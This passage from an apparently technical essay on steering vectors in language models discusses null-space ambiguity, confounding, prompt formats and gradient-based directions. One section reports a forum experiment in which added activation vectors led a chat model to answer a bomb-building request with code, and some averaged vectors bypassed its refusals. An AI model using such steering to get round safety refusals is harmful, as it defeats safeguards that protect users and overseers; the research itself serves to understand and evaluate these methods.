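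Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that w changes the scores of many tokens without consistently favouring the trait. This could explain why the trait scores hardly moved, but then v and v + w would be equivalent only for that trait, and their full outputs would differ. A proper test of the null-space argument would use vectors computed to lie in the null space, because random vectors almost always have a component outside it.

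### Null-space ambiguity is not confounding

Even if a null space exists, it doesn't cause the same problem as confounding. Add a third entry to the linear example, so that h = (s + r, r, m), where m is a detail of wording that the later layers ignore. Consider three possible steering vectors:

| Vector | Change in harm | Change in refusal | Change in m |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | +2 | 0 | 0 |
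| (2, 0, 5) | +2 | 0 | +5 |
| (4, 2, 0) | +2 | +2 | 0 |

The first two vectors have the same effect on the output: both change harm as intended and leave refusal unchanged. The third vector, the confounded mean difference, does change refusal. Adding a null-space component therefore preserves the concept's effect, while confounding adds the effect of another concept.

Any set of contrastive pairs also has only one mean difference. If the pairs differ only in harm, by 2, the result is (2, 0, 0), never (2, 0, 5), however many pairs there are, because researchers subtract the representations themselves. Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent if they produce the same outputs, even though they assume that the researcher can see the representations. They also prove that more data can't remove the ambiguity, but their proof is about estimating v from outputs, whereas researchers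 compute a mean difference from representations.

A researcher has to correct a confounded mean difference with more varied pairs. A null-space component needs no correction if the vector is only for steering, but it does matter for monitoring. Adding (1, −1, 0) or (1, −1, 5) to h produces the same output, but when used as probes, the first returns s and the second returns s + 5m, which is also sensitive to wording. A steering experiment therefore can't validate a probe, so Venkatesh and Kurapath are right that successful steering doesn't show what a vector represents.

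### Searching for orthogonal vectors

A 2024 report posted on an online forum gives better evidence that very different vectors can have similar effects. The researcher studied Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, which has 2,048-dimensional representations. Adding one vector at layer 8 made the model respond with Python code when asked about building a bomb. The researcher then used gradient descent to find other vectors that produced nearly the same representations at layer 16, requiring each new vector to be perpendicular to all the previous ones. Roughly 800 of these vectors also made the model respond with code.

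Unlike the random vectors, these vectors were optimised to be equivalent, so the differences between them are directions that had little effect on layer 16, at least for the prompt used in the search. The researcher reported that the behaviour carried over to other prompts.

However, the original vector had length 7, while the new ones had lengths of about 20. When the researcher shortened some of the new ones to 7, the model refused as usual. The new vectors may all share a small component along a single effective direction, g. The squared cosines between g and a set of perpendicular vectors can't add up to more than 1, so 800 vectors equally aligned with g can each have a cosine of at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. A vector of length 20 would then have a component of about 0.7 along g, the same as a vector of length 7 with a cosine of 0.1. Hundreds of perpendicular vectors could therefore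 work without the model having hundreds of separate directions for code.

This explanation is incomplete. If the effect depended only on the component along g, the average of 20 such vectors would keep that component and still produce code, but it produced a refusal. Averages did produce code after the researcher scaled them back up to the length of the individual vectors, so there may be a shared direction whose effect isn't linear. For vectors that made the model write science problems, the rescaled averages were less consistent and sometimes bypassed the model's refusals instead.

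### Vectors from different prompt formats

Braun and colleagues computed vectors from the same questions in different prompt formats, which varied in whether they included the answer, an instruction for or against the behaviour, and five worked examples. The vectors had similar average effects, but the cosines between vectors from different formats ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Across 36 datasets, each format's vectors had the opposite of the intended effect on 29% to 43% of the test questions.

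The vectors differ because the data do, not because of sampling noise. When the researchers drew new samples of 200 to 500 examples in the same format, the resulting vectors had cosines above 0.99. The representation comes from just after the model processes an answer or just before it chooses one, depending on whether the prompt already contains the answer. This explains why the contrasts differ, without any need to invoke a null space. Similar average effects also don't show that the vectors affect individual questions in the same way.

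*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) suggests that steering is unreliable because a single added vector can't capture a behaviour with a nonlinear representation. The formats may then give different linear approximations to the same nonlinear representation. If so, there is no single correct direction for better data to recover.

### Directions from gradients

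One way to avoid null-space components is to build the direction from gradients of the output. The gradient of the difference between two logits is J(x)ᵀe, where e has 1 for one token, −1 for the other and 0 elsewhere. For any n in the null space,

n·J(x)ᵀe = (J(x)n)·e = 0.

The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the null space. An average of gradients over many prompts is also perpendicular to any null space the prompts share.

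Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, compared mean differences in activations with mean differences in activation gradients on 15 tasks and ten models. For gender, they contrasted "she" and "he" as the next word in the same sentence. They chose steering strengths that made general language modelling only slightly worse. The activation differences were best at detecting concepts, but the gradient differences steered about twice as strongly.

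This advantage largely disappeared when the researchers used all layers instead of selecting the best one. The two methods also used different positions. Activation differences require the model to have read "she" or "he", while gradients are available just before it predicts the word, where steering has to act. The researchers measured only the effect on the next word.

A gradient gives the largest effect on the chosen output, regardless of what else changes, so stronger steering doesn't mean that it isolates the concept. In the two-entry example, the gradient of harm is the reading direction. A step of length 1 along it raises harm by 1.41, compared with 1 for the steering direction, but it also lowers refusal.

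A gradient direction will be good at steering the output the researcher chose, even if that was the wrong output. Gao and colleagues also built a direction from the gradients of the letter scores in their multiple-choice tests, where a small output-sensitive component produced most of the letter effect. The gradient direction had a larger letter effect than the mean difference, although the cosine between the two directions was only 0.33.

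*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that the directions later layers amplify most have erratic effects across prompts, while those near the null space have small but consistent effects. The paper therefore removes the most amplified part of the mean difference before steering. So a small effect on the output isn't enough reason to discard a component.

Researchers can measure these effects without computing the whole Jacobian. Automatic differentiation can calculate J(x)u directly for a chosen vector u, as *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) describes. Repeating this over many prompts would show how much u affects the output on each one and whether those effects are consistent.
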